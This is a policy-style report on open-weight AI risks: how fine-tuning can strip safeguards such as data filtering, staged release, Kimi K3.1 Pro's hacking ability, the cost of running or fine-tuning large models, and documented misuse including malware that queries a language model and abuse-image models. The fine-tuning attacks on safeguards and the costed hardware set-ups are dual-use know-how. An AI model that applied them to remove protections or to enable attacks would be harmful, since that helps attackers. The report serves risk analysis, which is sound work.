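Fine-tuning can even remove safeguards of this kind by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the strongest, the method that scrambles processing, by fine-tuning a protected model on encyclopedia text with no dangerous biology in it. The protection quickly stopped working. A hospital or software company adapting a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard in the same way without noticing. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the models with filtered training data, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

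Combining filtering with the scrambling method works better than using either alone. A filtered model with the scrambling method added resisted answering even when the researchers supplied the missing information, which filtering alone couldn't achieve. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology documents that they had deliberately corrupted. They reasoned that a model that had learned the wrong facts would probably be harder to teach the right ones. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions.

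### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also keep control for longer by staging the release, so that a few testers or the customers of a hosted service use the model before the weights are published. During that time, the developer can watch for unexpected misuse, then improve the safeguards or cancel the release of the weights. This is useful because testing before launch misses problems, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A staged release gives no protection once the weights are out.

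The value of a staged release therefore depends on how long the stages last and whether anyone is willing to stop the release. Moonshot allowed less than two weeks between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers and its deadline for publishing the weights. It announced that deadline at launch, before it could have learned anything from customers' use of the model. AISI published its test of the model on 8 December, more than a month after the weights appeared, so even an alarming report would have come too late to affect the release.

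Casper and colleagues also review technical compromises between closed and open release. A developer can let users run most of a model on their own machines while keeping a small part on its own servers. This slows the model down because the two parts have to keep exchanging data, and in tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. The developer could instead tie the model to particular secure chips, but every user would then need to own them. A third option is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it runs only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least tens of thousands of times larger.

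### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot's release is the most prominent attempt so far to apply data filtering to hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

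Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights roughly as planned. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (5 November 2026) confirms that they were on Hugging Face.

Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with a lot of additional training, and K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks. Leaving hacking material out of the later training can limit what the model learns from then on, but it doesn't erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, got their good results by filtering the training data from the very beginning.

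Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the company's in-house hacking test before the extra training. Training with hacking data raised the score by about 57 points. Training that was supposed to contain no hacking data raised it by about 48 points, more than four-fifths as much.

Some hacking material may have slipped through the filter, and the result comes from one test by the company that built the model. But the simplest explanation is that the model got better at hacking because it got better at programming and at working through long tasks.

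AISI's independent tests support this. They found the filtered model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, and AISI wrote that "we did not need to jailbreak or modify it", according to Martin. So filtering was the safeguard that mattered most here, and the filtered model could still complete whole attacks. AISI didn't compare it with an unfiltered Kimi, so its results can't show how much the filter helped, which only Moonshot has measured.

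Whether Moonshot kept its promise about the frontier depends on which frontier it meant. If the "absolute" frontier includes closed models, the promise rules out almost no open release, because the best open models trail closed ones by several months. If it means the best model that anyone can download, the record is mixed. On Moonshot's own test, the released model scored below DeepSeek's open rival. But the AI Security Institute described K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new ranges, which seems to extend the frontier of open models.

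### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works when the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in only a small share of documents. Details about a particular group of viruses fit that description. A model is unlikely to learn them from unrelated text, and most users will never need them.

General tendencies, such as being rude or trying to help with a crime, are much harder to remove by filtering training data. They don't depend on rare facts, so a model can learn them from the rest of the data. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and examples of harmful behaviour, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

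Hacking depends partly on knowledge, but much of the skill is ordinary programming. Someone who fixes security flaws has to recognise them, and often has to show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Removing a model's understanding of how programs fail therefore makes it worse at writing reliable ones. Coding is also one of the main uses developers sell these models for, so they can't afford to remove much of that understanding. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem for filtering because the offensive and defensive skills overlap so much.

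In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues added hacking practice to a model's training, but it hardly improved because it was generally weak at long tasks. Moonshot's model improved enormously even though Moonshot had taken hacking practice away, because its general skills got better. Both results suggest that a model's hacking ability depends mostly on general skills that no developer wants to remove.

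Knowledge removed by filtering is also harder for a model to replace in biology than in hacking. A model attacking a computer system can check whether an attempt worked and try again within seconds, so it can recover the missing knowledge by trial and error. A model advising on biology gets no feedback unless somebody tests its advice in a laboratory and reports back.

In biology, too, filtering removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. Vaccine researchers need to know about dangerous viruses, and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed plenty of harmless biology because it was designed to remove too much rather than miss anything. Researchers can get around this by giving the model the papers they need, but an attacker could do the same. Filtering only a few narrow topics would remove less harmless material, but Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that it gives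 less durable protection than filtering a whole scientific field, perhaps because a model that understands the rest of the field can fill in the gap.

### One unfiltered model is enough

Even a perfect filter protects only the model that has it. An attacker can choose any open model, and will presumably choose the one that is best at the task. If one developer removes dangerous biology and a competitor of similar ability doesn't, the attacker downloads the competitor's model. The first developer's filter then does very little to prevent misuse, and it makes the developer's own product slightly worse.

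Filtering by a single developer can delay misuse. If its model is well ahead of the others, people who want the missing ability must wait until an unfiltered model catches up. Moonshot didn't have that kind of lead in hacking. DeepSeek's open model had scored higher on Moonshot's test, so anyone put off by the filtering could already use DeepSeek's model instead.

Models already published stay available. If every leading open developer began filtering tomorrow, people would still have today's best unfiltered model on their hard drives, but it wouldn't get better unless someone paid to improve it. Filtering would therefore help a good deal in areas where today's open models aren't yet good enough to be a serious danger, and much less in areas where they already are.

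Getting every developer to filter its training data looks difficult. The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Filtering takes little computing power, but mistakes are expensive, because a developer may not discover until the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through or made the model worse. Filters also have to work in every language in the training data. A developer that removes too much also risks losing customers to competitors that don't filter.

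The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. It recommends that developers share filters for material relevant to biological and chemical weapons. More than 100 people contributed to the document, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so sharing filters has some support among both Chinese and American companies.

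Even with a shared filter, outsiders would need a way to check that every developer is really using it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who had publicly mentioned filtering harmful data had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Outsiders can test a published model and try to teach it the missing material, but that takes money and expertise, and they can only start once they have the weights.

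## How much computing power does one person need?

One person can run a small open-weight model on a gaming computer, or rent enough hardware to run one of the largest for about $100 an hour. Fine-tuning a very large model takes more skill and often many more machines. Training a frontier model takes about 100,000 specialised chips for five months, so only big companies and a few governments can do it. The common claim that "anyone" can use an open-weight model is therefore nearly true for small models, but using the largest ones takes a few thousand dollars and a lot of patience with technical problems.

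### Training, fine-tuning and running compared

Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some newer models have probably used more, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

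Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, while training takes about six. Kimi K3 also uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. According to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them divided among 896 "experts", and it picks 16 experts for each token. It therefore uses 104 billion weights, or about 200 billion operations, per token.

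To turn FLOP into time, Epoch AI divides by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that, one H100 would need roughly the following times:

| Task | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Train Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 days |
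| Run Kimi K3 for 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 15 hours |

The 300 million tokens match the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, and 100 million is the most AISI allowed for one run on its simulated networks.

The training run comes to about 350 million chip-hours. Even at $1.49 an hour, the lowest H100 rent in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), it would cost over $500 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A newcomer would have to spend more, because the final run accounts for less than half of what developers spend on computing for research.

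The times for Kimi K3 are underestimates because the model doesn't fit on one H100. For someone who only wants to run a large model, memory is a bigger obstacle than processing speed.

### Fitting 2.8 trillion weights into memory

A chip has to read the weights constantly, so they need to be in its own fast memory. Kimi K3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, but the experts it uses change from one token to the next, so all the weights have to be in that memory.

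Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits each, which is half a byte. The minimum is therefore:

2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take at least 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, which lowers the minimum to ten.

The real file is bigger, because Moonshot AI keeps some of the weights at higher precision. A user who posted a detailed report on the company's download page measured it at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 H100s or 12 H200s. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. The user ran it on 16 H200s, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip and 8 gigabytes set aside for text. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens across all conversations, less than a third of what Kimi K3 can handle in a single conversation.

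In a summary on Moonshot AI's page, another user wrote that anyone using Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, would need at least eight in practice. All eight fit in one server, which makes the set-up much simpler.

### Renting the hardware

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents H200 chips in groups of eight. At the cheapest rate in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, $5.97 per chip per hour, sixteen H200s cost about $96 an hour, or $2,300 a day. Eight B300s cost $112 an hour. These prices applied until October 2026, when AWS was due to update them. IntuitionLabs found that the H100 rate then rose by 15% in the United States, so the H200 and B300 rates may have risen too.

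The cheapest companies charge much less. Across the providers that IntuitionLabs compared, twenty H100s would cost between $30 and $140 an hour. The low end is a bit misleading because it comes from Vast.ai, a marketplace where the cheapest offer may be a single chip in somebody's server room. Kimi K3 needs all its chips to exchange data quickly, which twenty chips in different buildings couldn't do. Still, Vast.ai also advertises eight-chip machines suitable for Kimi K3, so a customer needn't buy one.

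Someone who owns the hardware doesn't have to deal with a cloud company. One commenter in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* thinks the most cost-effective option is a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers that Nvidia sells for AI work. All 16 would fit on a shelf. The commenter was arguing on a forum, though, and gave no measured speed.

### Paying a provider instead

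Renting a whole set of chips for one person is wasteful. In the test on 16 H200s, a single request produced 16.8 tokens a second, about three times as fast as most people read. At $96 an hour for the set, that is about $1,600 per million tokens written. When the same user sent 54 requests at once, total output rose to 147 tokens a second and the cost fell to about $180 per million.

The chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory, and several requests can share much of that work. Even with 54 requests, the 16 chips were using only about 0.2% of their peak arithmetic speed. An inference provider with thousands of customers and newer hardware can spread the cost over many more requests, so it can charge each customer far less. AISI's figure of $42 for a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cover about 26 minutes of renting sixteen H200s, and the user's machines took 13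 minutes just to load the model.

Paying a provider by use is the cheapest option. Private hardware costs more, but it provides secrecy and protection from being cut off. Renting bare machines provides some secrecy, because the cloud company doesn't normally see what the model is writing, though it knows who is paying if it checks.

### Fine-tuning a small model and a very large one

O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 17 hours on two H100 chips, which would cost about $50 to $200 at rental prices of $1.49 to $5.97 per chip per hour. Their models were small enough for a hobbyist to experiment with.

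Fine-tuning all of Kimi K3 usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the standard method stores each weight precisely, along with the latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. For 2.8 trillion weights that makes 45 terabytes, or about 320 H200s, which together cost $1,900 an hour. The job might take only a few hours, so the bill could still be in the thousands of dollars. Getting 320 chips to work together is harder than paying for them. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) write in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning of the model as a service, had to redesign parts of its software to do it. They describe the strain on its systems as "extraordinary", though they have a commercial reason to emphasize the difficulty.

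A cheaper option is to freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones. This needs little more memory than running the model, so a few dozen chips could be enough. It generally works better for changing a model's behaviour than for teaching it a lot of new material. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced actors. This seems right for full fine-tuning but is less convincing for running the model, because a day's use costs less than many people spend on a holiday.

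### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

Better chips and better methods both reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, though the gains come in jumps when a new generation arrives. Better methods can bring even faster gains. In a test summarized on Moonshot AI's page, a small helper model guessed the next few tokens and Kimi K3 checked the guesses. This raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same type of chip.

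Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. This range is too wide to be a good basis for forecasting any particular ability. But even at the slowest rate, a $42 attack would cost less than $5 a year later.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences of this kind of progress. The access effect is that more people can afford an existing ability. The performance effect is that everyone can get more out of the same budget, so the largest spenders can build something better than anyone has had before.

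According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year because developers spend about 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing. Someone with a fixed budget benefits only from the cheaper computing. That person can train a better model every year, but the ratio of the frontier's computing power to theirs still more than triples annually.

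If a frontier training run costs $500 million today, an individual with $5,000 can't afford one. If chips improved by 49% a year and nothing else changed, the same run would come within that budget in about 29 years. Assuming that better methods also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, it would take about eight years. Open-weight releases remove that wait, because the developer pays for the training and the individual pays only to run the model. The individual's access then depends mainly on how quickly good models get small enough to run cheaply.

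### How soon frontier abilities reach a home computer

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the best models, open or closed, from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500 at the time. Its 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with around 30 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, which takes up 15 gigabytes and leaves plenty of working memory. Kimi K3 would need about fifty such cards.

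One pair of models in the data shows how the estimate works. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 31 billion weights, which scored 53 on an index of general ability. OpenAI's closed model o1, released nearly eight months earlier in December 2024, had scored 52. By July, the frontier score had risen to 68.

The data end in August 2025, so the estimate is more than a year old. Since then, open models of any size have been about four months behind on average in Epoch AI's index, compared with an earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months. The home-computer lag may have shrunk too, but not necessarily, because many of the recent gains came from models too large for any home computer.

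If the lag were still 6 to 12 months, a gaming computer in December 2026 could match the frontier as it stood at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. The later end of that range would include Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. But Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The tests behind the estimate also mostly involve answering questions and chatting, while a break-in requires a model to keep track of a long plan. AISI found that even large open models did worse on long attacks than on short tasks.

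Epoch AI also writes that open models which run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. That number is surely too high if it means people with a $2,500 graphics card, but a dangerous ability can be a problem with far fewer users. And unlike someone renting a machine, the owner of a home computer can disconnect it from the internet once the model is on it, and nobody else will know what it's doing.

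### The shortage of memory chips

In 2026 this trend ran into a memory shortage. AI data centres have bought so much memory that it has become scarce and expensive for everyone else, including anyone who needs 1.56 terabytes of it.

Renters are paying more as well. In January, AWS raised its prices for reserved GPUs, the type of chip that runs AI models. The cloud architect Ivo Pinto, quoted by InfoQ (2026), called this unsurprising "given current GPU and RAM prices". AWS raised them again by about 20% in July, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Renting eight H100s cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and $47.76 by October 2026, a rise of 52%.

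Money wasn't always enough, either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, compares renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". (Some of the people governments worry about may find that less of an obstacle than most.)

The chip shortage has hardly affected people who can make do with old chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that rise may only reflect a change in which chips were on offer.

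Only a much worse shortage would keep these models away from people for long. Hardware rents have risen by half in 18 months, while the cost of a given level of performance has been falling by at least a factor of nine each year. The shortage matters most for people who want their own hardware for the largest models, since they have to buy all the memory at once.

### Training over many small sites

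If nobody could rent or build a huge data centre unnoticed, a group might try to train a model on many small computers linked over the internet. Large companies already split training between sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across several clusters. But each cluster was large, and the companies could pay for very fast connections between them.

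Volunteers with gaming computers would have a much harder time. If a gaming card does about a fifth as much arithmetic as an H100, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 200,000 cards a full year, even if they lost no time communicating. At $2,500 each, the cards would cost $500 million, so the group wouldn't save any money.

Computers that train a model together also have to keep sharing their adjustments to the weights, which is slow over home connections. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one full set of adjustments at two bytes per weight is 5.6 terabytes. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about five days to send it once, and training involves many thousands of adjustments. The computers can compress the data and share it less often, and researchers have trained much smaller models that way, but a model the size of Kimi K3 still wouldn't fit on a gaming card.

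Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which each site can do separately, sending back only the text of its attempts. Each site would still need enough memory to run the model, so a dozen rented servers would suit this better than many home computers. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently got much of its improvement from this stage, a group might be able to make a released model considerably more capable without using one large cluster. That seems a more realistic worry than someone secretly training a frontier model on home computers.

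### From a lone novice to a state

Safety testers often don't say what kind of attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. How much computing power an attacker can use depends mostly on money and skill, and skill is often harder to get.

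A lone novice with a few hundred dollars can pay an inference provider to run a model, or install free software and run a small one on a gaming computer. Other people have already made and shared many models that don't refuse requests. Running Kimi K3 on rented chips is harder. The user with 16 H200s first tried a popular program that had a memory fault, then got a second one working after two fixes, using settings that its makers still marked as unverified. Most novices would have given up, but they could ask a chatbot for help. Even a closed model has little reason to refuse, since installing Kimi K3 is legitimate.

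A skilled individual, such as an engineer who runs AI models at work, can afford to run the largest models for short periods. Renting sixteen H200s for a weekend costs about $4,600. The same person could fine-tune a small model for the price of a dinner, but would probably need help or a commercial service to retrain all of Kimi K3. A commercial service could look at the training data.

A criminal group can keep a large model running permanently. Sixteen H200s cost about $69,000 a month, which is a lot for a street gang, but a group that extorts companies for millions can afford it. The group needs only one competent engineer to set up the model for dozens of members, since the test server handled 54 requests at once. It could also sell access to outsiders. Some crimes don't justify this effort. A group that writes scam messages, for example, can use a small model and doesn't need 1.56 terabytes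 of memory.

Many states can afford to run and fine-tune any published model, but far fewer can train a frontier model themselves. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The state would also need chips and researchers. A government that lacks these gets hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of training for free when it downloads an open model. The richest states gain the least from open models because they could pay to train their own.

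## What have malicious actors done with open models so far?

The best-documented misuse of open models is the production of child sexual abuse images, for which many offenders prefer them to closed models. In hacking, Google has caught one government-backed group using a model through Hugging Face, but more of the published cases involve closed models such as Google's Gemini. The published totals for terrorism don't separate open models from closed ones. The overall record is skewed toward closed models because companies can watch for misuse of their own services, while nobody monitors a model running on a private computer.

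### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the foundation recorded age and sex.

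The rise is real, but the comparison with 2025 makes it look more sudden than it was. The new figures cover only still images, according to the Ukrainian news report *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (InternetUA, 2026), and 2025 was a low year for those. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Of these, 8,029 date from 2025, including 3,443 videos, which leaves about 4,600 still images for that year. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, so about 7,000 were still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, then reached 90% of the 2024 total in six months.

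The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 is harder to dismiss. The Internet Watch Foundation thinks the open video models that several developers released in 2025 may have contributed. Its analysts say offenders took up the new models immediately and may have switched from making pictures to videos. The foundation doesn't record that switch, so this is the analysts' impression. The totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them.

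There is better evidence that offenders prefer open models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls them "the tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse material, because they run offline and nobody moderates what people ask of them. Some dark web forums tell members not to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban anyone who tries. Members worry that a company could keep their data and trace them. Offenders give each other this advice, so it's good evidence of their motives.

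These models produce pictures and video instead of text, and offenders can adapt them on an ordinary home computer, so the memory shortage and the cost of renting chips do little to stop them. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on a single forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims or child actors.

One of the victims is a woman the foundation calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and pictures of the abuse spread widely. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained models on those pictures and offered the models as free downloads, so strangers can keep making new images of her abuse.

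The preference for open models may not extend beyond these forums. Other people use apps that make a clothed child appear naked, or companion sites that advertise on mainstream social media. A victim usually can't tell what kind of model such a service runs on. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing.

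### The Russian malware that used Hugging Face

In June 2025, Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. Joyce (2025) explains in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the malware posed as an image generator while it asked a language model on Hugging Face for commands to gather information about the victim's computer and copy documents. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

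Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, doesn't name the model. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, a summary of Google's fuller report, lists Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder among the models malware was using. Since the malware went through Hugging Face, Qwen2.5-Coder is more likely than Gemini.

PROMPTSTEAL is a real case of spies using what was probably an open model, but it's weak evidence that the model let them do anything new. A competent programmer could write commands to copy documents in a few minutes, and APT28 presumably has programmers who can do this. The benefit was more likely concealment, because the suspicious commands weren't written into the program, where security software could find them.

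The hackers also gave up most of the privacy that an open model offers. Every request went over the internet to a service that could have refused it or cut off access. Running the model on their own server would have avoided relying on that service, though the malware would still have had to contact the server.

Other malware has relied on Gemini. HONESTCUE, which Google discovered in September 2025, requested pieces of code that each looked harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* attributes it to one person or a small group with modest skills, probably still testing the idea. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sent Gemini a description of the screen and tapped whatever the model selected. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, which the developer of an open model couldn't have done.

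### A zero-day exploit from an unknown model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the first time Google has found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's makers have had a chance to fix it. Several established criminal groups were planning to use this one against many victims at once. It got around two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, though the attackers still needed a valid password. Google told the tool's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

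Google inferred the use of AI from the code's many tutorial-style explanations, which criminals don't usually include, and from a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

The code's style is strong evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. It argues that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that language models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools often miss.

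Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, and it doesn't name another model. They could have used a rival company's service or run an open model on their own machines, so this case of AI misuse can't be counted as misuse of an open model.

### Attacks reported since the summer of 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 describe attackers giving more of their work to AI agents. One criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider's coverage of Google's September report. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* that it's now safe to assume every attacker uses AI in some way.

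In November, Google reported a system that exploited known flaws without human input. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the software's makers had already published fixes, so only those who hadn't installed them were at risk. Exploiting known flaws is less impressive than finding new ones, but many organisations are slow to install updates.

These reports are good evidence that attackers can automate more of their work, but much weaker evidence about open weights, because an agent can run on an open or a closed model.

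Another intrusion suggests how an attacker could run a large model without paying for it. SecurityBrief US reports that an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services, started new machines and requested more graphics chips to keep unauthorised AI work going. Running Kimi K3 on sixteen rented chips costs about $2,300 a day, but an attacker using a hijacked account would leave the victim with the bill. The cloud company would also see the victim's name on the account.

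### Xanthorox and the demand for closed models

If open models were the obvious choice for criminals, we would expect sellers of criminal AI tools to use them too. Xanthorox was supposed to be an example. Its sellers advertised it as a private AI built for hacking and hosted on their own machines, and claimed it would write malware and scam messages without the restrictions of a commercial chatbot.

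The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the service relied on several commercial and other outside AI products, including Gemini, so customers who had paid for privacy were sending at least some of their requests to Google. The sellers had combined these products with free, open-source software for running agents and talking to chatbots. Using open-source software doesn't make the underlying models open-weight. Google disabled the accounts it could identify.

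Even if Xanthorox was a single lazy fraud, other criminals go to a lot of trouble to reach closed models. Google describes a black market in stolen access keys, which let a buyer use a commercial model at somebody else's expense. By May 2026 it was also seeing automated systems that registered many accounts to exploit free trials. Criminals wouldn't bother doing this if a model they could download for free worked equally well.

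Google's findings about Xanthorox come from late 2025, when the best open models were further behind closed models at hacking than they are now. A criminal who chose Gemini over the open models of 2025 might choose differently now that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. But running an open model is still less convenient than using a stolen API key, which works immediately.

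### Terrorism and mass violence

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the broadest public count of violent cases. The London non-profit tracks incidents in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", and by July 2026 it had listed more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

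The organisation gives no separate figure for open models. The number could be zero or a large share of the total.

The tracker can include deaths from an attack because the attacker used AI while planning it, even if the attack would have happened anyway. The total of seventy deaths is therefore not an estimate of how many people would be alive without AI. Estimating that would require examining each case to work out what the attacker learned from the model and whether they could have found it elsewhere.

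Cases involving closed chatbots are probably easier to document. Police can ask a company for a suspect's conversations, but if the suspect ran a model privately, police need the computer it ran on, and the suspect may have deleted everything. Some attackers may have used an open model without anyone finding out, and those attacks wouldn't appear in the tracker.

### Why private use rarely reaches the record

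In February 2025, OpenAI reported a Chinese surveillance project that monitored Western social media for criticism of the Chinese state. OpenAI called it "Peer Review" and believed its operators had built it on Meta's open-weight Llama. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models*, OpenAI discovered the project because a developer allegedly used OpenAI's own technology to fix the code. OpenAI would not have discovered it this way if the developer had used Llama instead.

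Investigators usually learn about open models through a lapse of this kind, or because something else leaves the attacker's computer:

| Case | Model | Type | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Adapted image and video models | Mostly open on dark web forums | Analysts found the images and read the forums |
| Peer Review | Probably Llama | Open | A developer also used OpenAI's service |
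| PROMPTSTEAL | Probably Qwen2.5-Coder | Open, hosted online | Google studied the malware |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Closed | Google studied the malware |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and others | At least partly closed | Google investigated the service |
| 2026 zero-day | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Google studied the exploit |

None of the hacking cases in the table involves someone running a language model on their own computer. Such use may be rare, or it may be common but go undetected.

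Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. If investigators traced 20% of the closed-model attacks and 2% of the open-model attacks, the public record would contain 20 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that criminals preferred closed models by ten to one. These detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

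Even a company that monitors its own service well sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, as one Chinese influence operator did. Someone could plan a campaign with ChatGPT and use an open model for the requests that ChatGPT would refuse, so that OpenAI would see only the harmless requests.

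Evidence about child abuse images is the main exception, because analysts get it from the images and from offenders' conversations rather than from a company's logs. Open models dominate in this area, which suggests that the logs may be missing misuse of open models elsewhere. But offenders who make these images have unusually strong reasons to choose open models. They need only a home computer, and they could go to prison if they were traced, whereas a Russian government hacker risks little more than losing an account.

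The record proves that particular kinds of misuse have happened, but it can't show how common they are or whether criminals generally prefer open models to closed ones. More company reports won't fix this, since they all miss the same information. Examining computers seized from hackers would help more, because investigators could see which models the hackers had downloaded and what they had used them for.

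The public record also lags behind actual misuse. CyberInsider's account of Google's September report includes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026, two to five months earlier. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. With a similar delay, the public might not hear until spring 2027 about a serious attack that used the model that month, even if investigators caught it.

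## How much more harm could one person do with a capable open model?

A capable open model probably helps a lone attacker most with hacking, because it can carry out much of the attack itself. In biology, models make novices far better at answering difficult questions, but in a laboratory trial they hardly helped novices do the practical work. The gain is probably modest for attacks with guns and bombs, because these have never required much expertise. Nobody has a good estimate of the total extra deaths or damage.

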